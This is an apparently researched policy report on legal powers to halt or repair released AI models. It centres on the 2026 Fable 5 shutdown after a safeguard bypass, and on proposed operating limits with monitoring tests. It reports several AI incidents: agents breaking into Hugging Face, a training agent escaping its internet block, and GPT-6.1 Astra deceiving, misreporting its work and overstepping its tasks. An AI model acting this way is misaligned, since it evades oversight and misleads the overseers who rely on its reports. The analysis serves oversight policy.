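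Lawsuits over released products could affect users sooner. In June the Florida Attorney General asked a court to stop certain OpenAI practices in the state and end what the complaint calls a dangerous public nuisance. At least eight states have sued over harm they attribute to ChatGPT.

Courts can act before a full trial, but an appeal can delay their orders. In May 2020 California sued Uber and Lyft, partly under the same competition law, over how they classified their drivers. The state won a preliminary injunction on 10 August, but an appeal court put it on hold ten days later. In November, before the injunction took effect, voters changed the law.

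### China and Britain

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report it to the authorities. Officials can inspect the service and require the provider to explain its training data and algorithms. Where no other law sets the penalty, they can order corrections, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The provider can challenge a penalty through administrative review or in court. This is one of the clearest powers anywhere to make a company repair a released model, but "illegal content" in China includes political speech, so officials can use the power for censorship as well as safety.

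Britain has no general AI law, and its AI Security Institute can test models but can't order a company to withdraw one. The closest power is held by Ofcom, the communications regulator, under the Online Safety Act. If a covered service breaches its duties and the risk of harm justifies it, Ofcom can ask a court to make internet providers block access. In urgent cases the court can act on a likely breach before Ofcom has proved one. Ofcom can demand information from the company, which can appeal. On 12 January 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into X over Grok's images, but said it couldn't investigate images made in the separate Grok app because the Act didn't cover every kind of chatbot. The government said the following month that it would close that gap.

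### Repair or report

| Power | Trigger | Main source of evidence | Appeal | Strongest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU national authorities | A suspected danger, then a proven breach | Authority's own evaluation | Hearing, then national courts | Ban or recall in one country |
| EU AI Office, for systems | Suspected breach | Company records, inspections, complaints | EU courts | Recall |
| European Commission, for models | "Necessary and appropriate" | Company's answers, Commission's tests | EU courts | Recall |
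| SB 53 | Unreported incident or broken framework | Developer | State courts | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Unreported incident or other breach | Developer | State courts | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| California competition and nuisance law | Unlawful, unfair or deceptive conduct, or a public nuisance | State investigation, including subpoenas | State appeal courts | Injunction |
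| June 2026 executive order | Developer volunteers | Government access before release | None needed | No compulsory result |
| China's generative AI rules | Serious breach, or refusal to correct one | Provider and inspectors | Administrative review or courts | Suspension |
| UK Online Safety Act | Breach by a covered service | Ofcom and the company | Tribunal or higher court | Court-ordered block |

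The EU's rule on sexual images and China's rule on illegal content both require a company to repair a safeguard that fails after release. The European Commission could use its wider powers over models for the same purpose, but only if it learned of the failure and chose to act. Articles 20 and 26 of the EU AI Act will add automatic duties for high-risk systems from December 2027. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require documents and reports, and the weakening of a safeguard will often not count as an incident under either law.

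None of these laws specifies how weak a safeguard may become before the system has to stop, or how long the developer has to repair it. A reactor's licence sets both limits in advance, but an authority dealing with a weakened AI filter has to set them during the incident, usually relying on data from the developer, whose lawyers contest the decision.

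## Why was Claude Fable 5 withdrawn, and what did the halt show?

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department forced the company to take it offline. The department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may send or sell abroad. It acted after researchers at Amazon reported a bypass of the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the restricted Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The department never publicly justified the halt, and the order's wording became public through the press.

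### From release to shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way past the new model's cybersecurity safeguards while testing it, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Anthropic's Mythos models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

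According to a source at Anthropic, at 1 p.m. on 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic didn't, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter's main sentence, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to have a licence before exporting or transferring the models to any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline for everyone.

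The letter covered foreigners inside the United States, such as a Canadian working in Texas or Anthropic's own foreign employees, as well as users abroad, because US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, which is plausible because an online service may know where its users are and how they pay but seldom knows their citizenship. The letter did not order a general shutdown, but it threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic could comply immediately only by switching the models off. Its other models stayed available.

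### Two accounts of the same report

| | Officials | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the bypass gave users | Dangerous hacking abilities | Minor software flaws that weaker models also find |
| Evidence | Amazon's findings, which the National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed | Only spoken evidence from the government |
| Before the order | Hours of asking the company to fix or withdraw the model | A 90-minute deadline with no details of the threat |

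Neither column has much independent support. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5. The NSA's review is known from press reports such as Digital Today's. The report that a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass came from unnamed sources. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was unclear what evidence the government had for suspecting this, and that Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

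The claims about the 90-minute deadline, the lack of written evidence and the comparison with weaker models all come from Anthropic or people close to it. So does the claim, in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. The best outside support for Anthropic's account comes from Katie Moussouris, the head of the security firm Luta Security. After reading Amazon's report, she told Axios that the government's response was out of line with its contents, though she had got the report from Anthropic.

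Anthropic's account also grew less reassuring. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, described a demonstration that had found a few minor flaws, all previously known. On 30 June Anthropic added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but still called this routine defensive work. Yet a list Anthropic published in July places exploit development in the second most dangerous of four categories, one that Fable 5 should block.

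Anthropic says Fable 5 added nothing, because at least eight other models could write the same code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing they lacked. But it still showed that the safeguard was weak, and it leaves open what else the same bypass could have unlocked. Anthropic says the bypass worked only on probably harmless requests that are blocked as a safety margin. However, its announcement compares models on the flaws in Amazon's report and describes no attempt to use the bypass on harder ones, which is the test a regulator would most want to see.

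### What the government said it feared

In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but he did not explain there why this risk required the restrictions. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, faced questions in Congress about Jassy's warning. According to S&P Global (2026), he said "It wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risk of spreading the model. When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models.

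That answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the halt and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly made the halt necessary. They may have formed that opinion only after the order, and a statement from CAISI would help to settle the matter.

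The bypass also can't explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which already lacked some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic controlled that model's risk by choosing who could use it. Herrera and Nolan, citing The Washington Post, describe a separate dispute over who got access. The government had approved 111 organisations to use Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

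Officials may therefore have worried both that one model's filter was weak and that the other model had too many users. These problems need different remedies, and a company can't tell which to offer if the order mentions neither.

### The terms of return

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, but by 16 June the talks had stalled. The press reported that officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no known method can provide. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what criteria had to be met to lift the order and who would decide (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

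On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed off, even though it had more safeguards. This is understandable, because officials can vet a short list of users, whereas the safety of a public model depends on its filters. But Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that it wasn't clear how Anthropic had dealt with the original concerns.

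Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June. DW lists three things that Anthropic had agreed to do:

- detect and address security risks proactively
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

Anthropic promised government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Access to the safeguards is the most valuable of these commitments, because it lets the government measure how well they work instead of asking the company.

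The terms were a worse restart test than the one at Tricastin, where France's regulator specified the earthquake that the embankment had to survive. Nobody published the standard that Fable 5 had to meet, before or after the talks. A promise to be proactive has no measurable threshold, so officials could find at almost any time that Anthropic had broken it. Lutnick could then bring back the licence requirement, because he kept the right to do so if circumstances changed or if Anthropic should "fail to adhere to its commitments", according to the letter quoted by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman.

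### Who checked the 99 per cent?

The technical part of the settlement was the new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported bypass in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic trained it in close cooperation with the government, and CAISI tested the new safeguards. But both the figure and the report of CAISI's favourable opinion come from Anthropic. In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts behind the figure or say whether they included variations that a determined attacker would try.

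A user can also keep trying. If 1 attempt in 100 got through, 100 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Monitoring should catch some people who do this. Anthropic says the few replies that get through may contain some information, but not enough to help an attacker. That claim matters more than the percentage, and it too needs an outside check.

The classifier's blocking rate covers only one bypass, and Anthropic expects people to find others. The company also did not publish a figure for the extra interruptions to harmless coding work. A filter that blocked every request about code would stop this bypass 100 per cent of the time, so the blocking rate means little without the rate of false alarms.

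Anthropic opened a channel through which outsiders can report new cybersecurity bypasses. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* found it markedly more open than usual, because researchers don't have to sign a secrecy agreement and may publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. But the channel doesn't pay researchers, and it excludes other dangers such as biological weapons.

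### Scoring a bypass

The dispute over whether Amazon's finding was serious led Anthropic and its partners to draft their severity scale for bypasses. Raters score a bypass on how much it helps an attacker, how broad it is, how easily it can be turned into an attack and how easily it can be discovered. The scores add up to a provisional level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Raters may not lower this level, but they may raise it, for example if the developer has no quick fix or if the bypass is more dangerous when combined with others.

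However, a bypass that scores zero for helping an attacker gets level 0, even if it is easy to use and widely known. Anthropic said Amazon's bypass took attackers no further than existing tools, which would put it at level 0. The officials said it unlocked dangerous abilities, which would raise the score. With the scale, the two sides could have seen exactly where they disagreed, but they couldn't have resolved the disagreement without someone they both trusted to compare the bypass with existing tools.

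The draft also doesn't say when a model should be taken offline. For the most severe bypasses, such as one attackers are using to devastate power grids, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary repairs as soon as it confirms the severity. A government could reasonably want the model switched off while the company works on the repairs.

### Was the halt justified?

The case for the order starts with Anthropic's own warnings that models of this class were too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. When a credible source reports a way around those safeguards, a regulator has good reason to halt the model and investigate. Amazon was a credible source because it stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. Most users could also go back to whatever they had used before 9 June. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* severely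 criticizes the government's approach, but accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

This argument supports a short halt for a specific check. The NRC needed a shutdown to inspect Davis-Besse's nozzles, but testers can examine a model without withdrawing it from the public, so a halt only protects the public while they work. The check looks fairly quick. Testers run the bypass on weaker models, then see whether it makes Fable 5 do anything those models can't. Anthropic says it had done the first part by the evening of 12 June, but Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. During that time the talks also covered protocols for future models, which may be worth having but don't help determine whether this bypass was dangerous.

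Anthropic could also have taken the narrower measure of sending nearly all cybersecurity questions to a weaker model while everyone examined the report. Fable 5 had launched with the same restriction on biology questions. The wider filter might have missed this bypass too, but testers could have checked that in a day or two. Either side could have proposed the measure. Officials said Anthropic resisted any fix, and an unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the halt would never have happened if the company had taken the report seriously.

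A regulator may act on lost trust, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom after it found operators asleep. But Amodei had only disagreed about how serious a finding was, which operators often do, sometimes correctly.

The halt also interrupted safety work, because organisations were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers found them. Approved American organisations lost access for at least two weeks, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it for its other partners at home and abroad. If Kimi K2.7 can do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report, the order did not keep those capabilities from China.

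Critics who call the halt arbitrary point to the government's history with Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the order as "arbitrary, post-hoc" and expresses doubt that the model had seriously frightened officials. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. An official told Axios that the government had singled out Anthropic because no other model on the market reached the level of Mythos.

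That distinction is real and may be the whole explanation. But officials had known about Mythos's abilities since April, and a source close to Anthropic says the company notified them of Fable 5's release several times and heard no objection. A written finding, even with the technical details removed, would have let outsiders judge whether the government acted because of a danger or a grudge. It would also have protected the department if its reasons were good.

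### An order that nobody tested in court

The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and the other lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence because an item might reach a foreign military intelligence service.

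Both powers concern exports, but a person who uses Fable 5 online never receives a copy of it. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. Congress was considering a bill to extend the department's powers to remote access, which suggests that legislators thought the powers didn't already cover it. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department regularly sends private letters of this kind about computer chips for China but had never sent one this broad. Kessler told Congress that no other department had to review the letter.

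Anthropic didn't challenge the order in court. A company negotiating with a department for the return of its best product has good reason not to sue it. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that one customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to set the order aside. The Californian company makes software for lawyers, and its developers in Canada had lost access. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court little to decide. A right of appeal gives much less protection if a halt can end before a judge rules and then start again under the same letter.

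### Licensing in practice

The executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any licensing of AI models, but ten days later Anthropic needed a licence. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to only a small group of partners, and it waited until July for approval of a wider launch. Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, concludes that no single step created a licensing system but that the steps together amount to one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the other side of American politics, reaches much the same conclusion.

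Kessler's testimony supports them. When asked what would make the next company come forward voluntarily, he replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI agreed to a limited release two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic, though it might have done so anyway.

A reactor licence restrains its owner, but it also specifies which equipment must work and how long a repair may take. AI developers face a similar restraint without knowing the equivalent requirements, so "licensing" is in one respect too generous a word. The government reportedly finished its framework in early August and kept it secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis published by Lawfare on 13 October, found that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who could see it, or whether it stopped companies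 from sharing models with other governments.

This kind of secrecy can also reduce the evidence the government receives. Anthropic has promised to tell the government about significant bypasses, and any such report could now lead to another order. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that companies may stop sharing findings with CAISI if disclosure can trigger enforcement. It proposes public criteria, a notice period and a way to appeal. Before suspending a widely used model, the government would also have to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

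The written finding would have corrected the worst fault of the June order. The 30-day limit would have made no difference, since the halt ended sooner. Requiring ongoing harm goes too far, because a government could not act on a dangerous bypass until someone had used it. France's regulator could not have met that standard at Tricastin, where the embankment was still standing.

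## Could AI systems be given operating limits like those of reactors and aircraft?

When the Commerce Department halted Fable 5, nobody had yet decided how weak its safeguards could become before the model had to go offline. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, had urged developers to plan for such cases. They borrowed their method from cybersecurity teams, which write their response plans before an attack.

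"Deployment Corrections" describes five ways a developer can restrict a released model. It can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove or filter some abilities, ban certain uses, or shut the model down. The developer decides in advance what will trigger a restriction and who may impose it, and arranges a fallback for customers. In one hypothetical case, a company raises the number of requests users may send each hour, and people then build agents that run a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it has approved beforehand, such as emergency services.

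Others have since given similar advice. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* asked developers to set risk thresholds in advance and be prepared to pause if the safeguards for a threshold weren't in place. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), from the same institute as the original proposal, added that the restrictions need preset thresholds and continuous logging. In November 2026 Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh were still recommending preset thresholds, with ways to reduce a model's functions, return to an earlier version or shut it down.

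### Turning the advice into a rule

Reactor licences and airlines' minimum equipment lists start by listing the equipment and functions that must work. An AI equivalent would list a model's refusal training, classifiers, misuse monitoring, access limits and off switch, and would require them on every service that runs the model. Anthropic's biology classifiers were off on its contractor platforms for months while they were on in its public products.

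Each safeguard then needs a regular test that would reveal a failure. To test a classifier, testers can send it dangerous requests, including every known bypass. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests that check that old bypasses stay blocked in the company's Astra models. To test monitoring, testers can send harmless requests with a hidden mark and see whether they appear in the records.

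Marked requests show only that the monitor receives the traffic, so testers also have to plant misbehaviour to learn whether the monitor detects it. Many monitors read a model's written reasoning, and Fortune (2026) notes that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that this reasoning doesn't always reflect the model's real motives.

The rule also has to define "degraded" and "inoperable". In OpenAI's tests that tried to bypass refusal training, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. A regulator could define refusal training as degraded when a model refuses less than 90 per cent of such requests in these tests, and as inoperable below 80 per cent. By that standard, GPT-5.6 Sol's refusal training would have been inoperable from the start, although a less capable model can do less harm.

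The required level of safeguards should therefore rise with the model's abilities. Stelling and colleagues describe paired thresholds. If a model reaches a certain level of danger, its safeguards must reach a matching level, and the company should pause development or release until they do.

### An invented example: 20 per cent of traffic goes unmonitored

Suppose a model answers 10 million requests a day and the company monitors all of them for misuse. One request in 100,000 is dangerous. Classifiers stop 95 per cent of those, and the monitoring is there to catch the rest. One night a software update disconnects the monitoring from 20 per cent of the traffic. All these figures are invented, as is the operating limit:

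| Part of the limit | Rule for monitoring |
|---|---|
| Required safeguard | Monitoring of all traffic on every service |
| Test | Marked requests through every service, every 10 minutes |
| Degraded | Up to half of the traffic unmonitored |
| Inoperable | More than half unmonitored, or the share unknown |
| Compensatory measure | A weaker model answers the unmonitored traffic within 1 hour |
| Repair deadline | 24 hours if degraded, 1 hour if inoperable |
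| Halt | At the deadline, the company shuts off the unmonitored traffic. After 7 days it halts the whole service, unless it has found the cause and ruled it out elsewhere |
| Restart test | An outside tester sends 300 marked requests through the repaired part and finds all of them in the records |

With 20 per cent of its traffic unmonitored, the safeguard is degraded. The middle columns below show what would happen if the company did nothing:

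| Time since the fault | Unmonitored requests | Dangerous answers nobody notices | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 83,000 | 0.04 | Switch that traffic to a weaker model |
| 1 day | 2 million | 1 | Shut that traffic off |
| 1 week | 14 million | 7 | Halt everything if the cause is still unknown |

After an hour there is only about a 1 in 25 chance that a dangerous answer has slipped through, so shutting off a fifth of the service would be excessive. Switching to a weaker model is less disruptive and limits the harm while engineers look for the fault. After a day the company has to shut off that fifth, partly to keep the temporary arrangement from becoming permanent. The other customers notice no change. The wider halt after a week follows the NRC's reasoning at D.C. Cook, where the owner hadn't found out why a generator failed.

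The deadline depends heavily on how attackers behave. The table assumes that they are spread evenly across the traffic. If they learned which part was unmonitored and all moved there, dangerous answers would come five times as often, and the first would be expected after about five hours. A regulator that expected this should cut the deadline from 24 hours to five.

The company also saves a little money while the fault lasts. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its research work takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work itself. At that rate, leaving a fifth of the traffic unmonitored would save about 4 per cent of the computing power the model uses. Even this small saving is a reason not to let the company choose its own deadline.

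### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI already has a time limit like this for its own staff. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the limit, which the company announced in August 2026 after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something worrying. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, or they are expected to pause the work. As with a reactor's repair deadline, nobody has to prove that continuing is dangerous.

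An incident soon tested the rule. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how an agent in training bypassed its internet block on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. If the 30-minute limit applied, and a breach of the internet block seems a clear case for it, staff stopped the job about two hours late. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers.

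In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that Control Room cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. If Control Room fails, every research job loses access to its model. Of OpenAI's published practices, this is the closest to a reactor's operating limit, because losing a protective function stops the work automatically, with no time allowed for repair.

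But Control Room wouldn't help with the hypothetical fault, because it could be working perfectly while a separate monitor missed a fifth of the traffic. It also covers only research. OpenAI says it can already take down its public models when required, but a regulator would still need a rule for when to require it.

OpenAI also sets its own restart tests. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. It restarted that run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements that it had written itself were in place. In its account, OpenAI mentions no outside check before the restart. Fable 5 went through government tests before its return, but they were not based on a published standard.

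### Promises to pause

Developers' frameworks contain broader conditions for stopping. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, the company must also have safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. However, the company decides what counts as sufficient. In 2025 it also added a provision under which it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025).

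A company can also withdraw a promise. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments when revising their frameworks, without clear justification. In February 2026 Anthropic, which had scored highest in their review, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The usual argument against such a commitment is that a company that pauses alone gives up its lead to rivals who may be less careful.

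That is a serious argument about developing new models, where a pause can last months. It is a much weaker reason to keep a released model running with a broken filter, since the repair may take a day and rivals gain little meanwhile. A company could decline to promise a pause in development and still accept operating limits on its products.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Both companies may have been right about their own systems, but without preset conditions, outsiders had no standard for checking either decision.

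### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because of its own safety tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on telling users about its work.

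OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that the company will sometimes accept a commercial loss for safety. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*, Anthropic launched a competing model, Sonnet 5.5, the same day. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) later named GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model that needed more time to meet the company's standards.

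Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a safeguard failed in a product that people were already using, because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra. Jain also described a trade-off, because a model that keeps stopping to ask permission may give up too easily. The new version was less "lazy" than the old one but worse at staying within bounds. Someone had to decide how much overstepping to accept in exchange for more persistence, and a regulator would need to express that decision as a number, such as the highest acceptable rate of unauthorised actions in a given test.

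### Limits without reliable risk figures

Engineers can estimate a reactor's core damage frequency, but nobody can make a comparable calculation of the chance that a weakened AI filter will lead to a catastrophe. A 24-hour deadline could therefore be far too long or needlessly short. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing the most advanced training runs, but admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

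The first reactor deadlines had a similar weakness, since they were based partly on experience and engineering judgement. A regulator can start with quantities it can measure, such as the share of traffic a monitor covers, and revise the deadlines as it learns how often safeguards fail and how long repairs take. Because the early numbers will be rough, the first required step should be quick and cause little disruption, like the switch to a weaker model. The lack of risk figures is a better argument against letting developers calculate their own extensions, as some reactor owners may, than against setting deadlines.

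Tests also go out of date. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. ExploitBench measures a model's abilities, but a test of safeguards can go out of date in the same way if a developer trains its filter on the test questions.

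The operating limit should allow the test questions to change. It could require an outside tester to replace some of them every month and keep the new ones secret, while retaining the rest to check that nothing has got worse. A pass should also expire when the developer changes the model or the safeguard. This costs more than testing a pump, and results from different months won't be strictly comparable.

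### Customers and rivals

A halt can hurt people who rely on the model, including some who may use it for safety. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers write the possible restrictions into customers' contracts and agree on fallbacks beforehand. Preset limits make this easier, because a hospital that knows it could lose the model after 24 hours can prepare. The regulator could also let approved customers stay on the weaker model after the deadline. It should approve customers whose work is important and who are unlikely to misuse the model, regardless of how much they spend.

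Rivals who keep running are a bigger problem for a voluntary limit than for a legal one. If every company selling in a market must meet the same limit, none of them loses customers there by obeying it. In the invented example, the company loses at most a fifth of its sales for each day of the halt's first week. This loss is modest and gives the company a good reason to repair the fault quickly.

Companies abroad could still gain ground, especially if the limits also covered development. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a joint letter asking governments to help build tools that could slow automated AI development. OpenAI has also proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before going further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before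 labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal does not specify where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass it.

### Copies, finished work and internal use

Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), a halt can't recall the model, because anyone may have a copy. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their plan and rightly call the restrictions largely unenforceable for them. A regulator could still stop companies from hosting the model, but it can realistically prevent copying only before publication. It should therefore require stronger evidence of safety before weights are published than it would for a model the developer can still switch off.

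Some of a model's work also stays in use after the model is halted. Barrett and colleagues tried out a safety argument for a fictional robot maker that uses an AI agent to write code. The argument relied partly on the company being able to take the agent down if it misbehaved. One challenge they raised was that products already shipped could contain the agent's code. For agents like this, an operating limit would have to require a search through past work as well as a halt. The search is possible only if the developer or customer has kept records of what the agent wrote.

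Developers also use models internally, where the public can't see them. 日本時事新聞 reports that models in internal use at OpenAI can reach the internet, the company's source code and its staff's messages. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* notes that the company didn't say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally. Withholding the model from release protected customers, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been running in an internal test.

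After a series of incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks and rebuilt the safeguards around it. It now has an alignment test that can block internal use of GPT-6 Astra and similar models. These are sensible measures, but outsiders know of them only because the company chose to publish them.

Operating limits could also cover internal services, as long as inspectors could see the records. Control Room would be a good place to start because it records every job it terminates. An inspector could compare the termination times with the alert times to see whether staff stopped each job within 30 minutes or let it run for two and a half hours.
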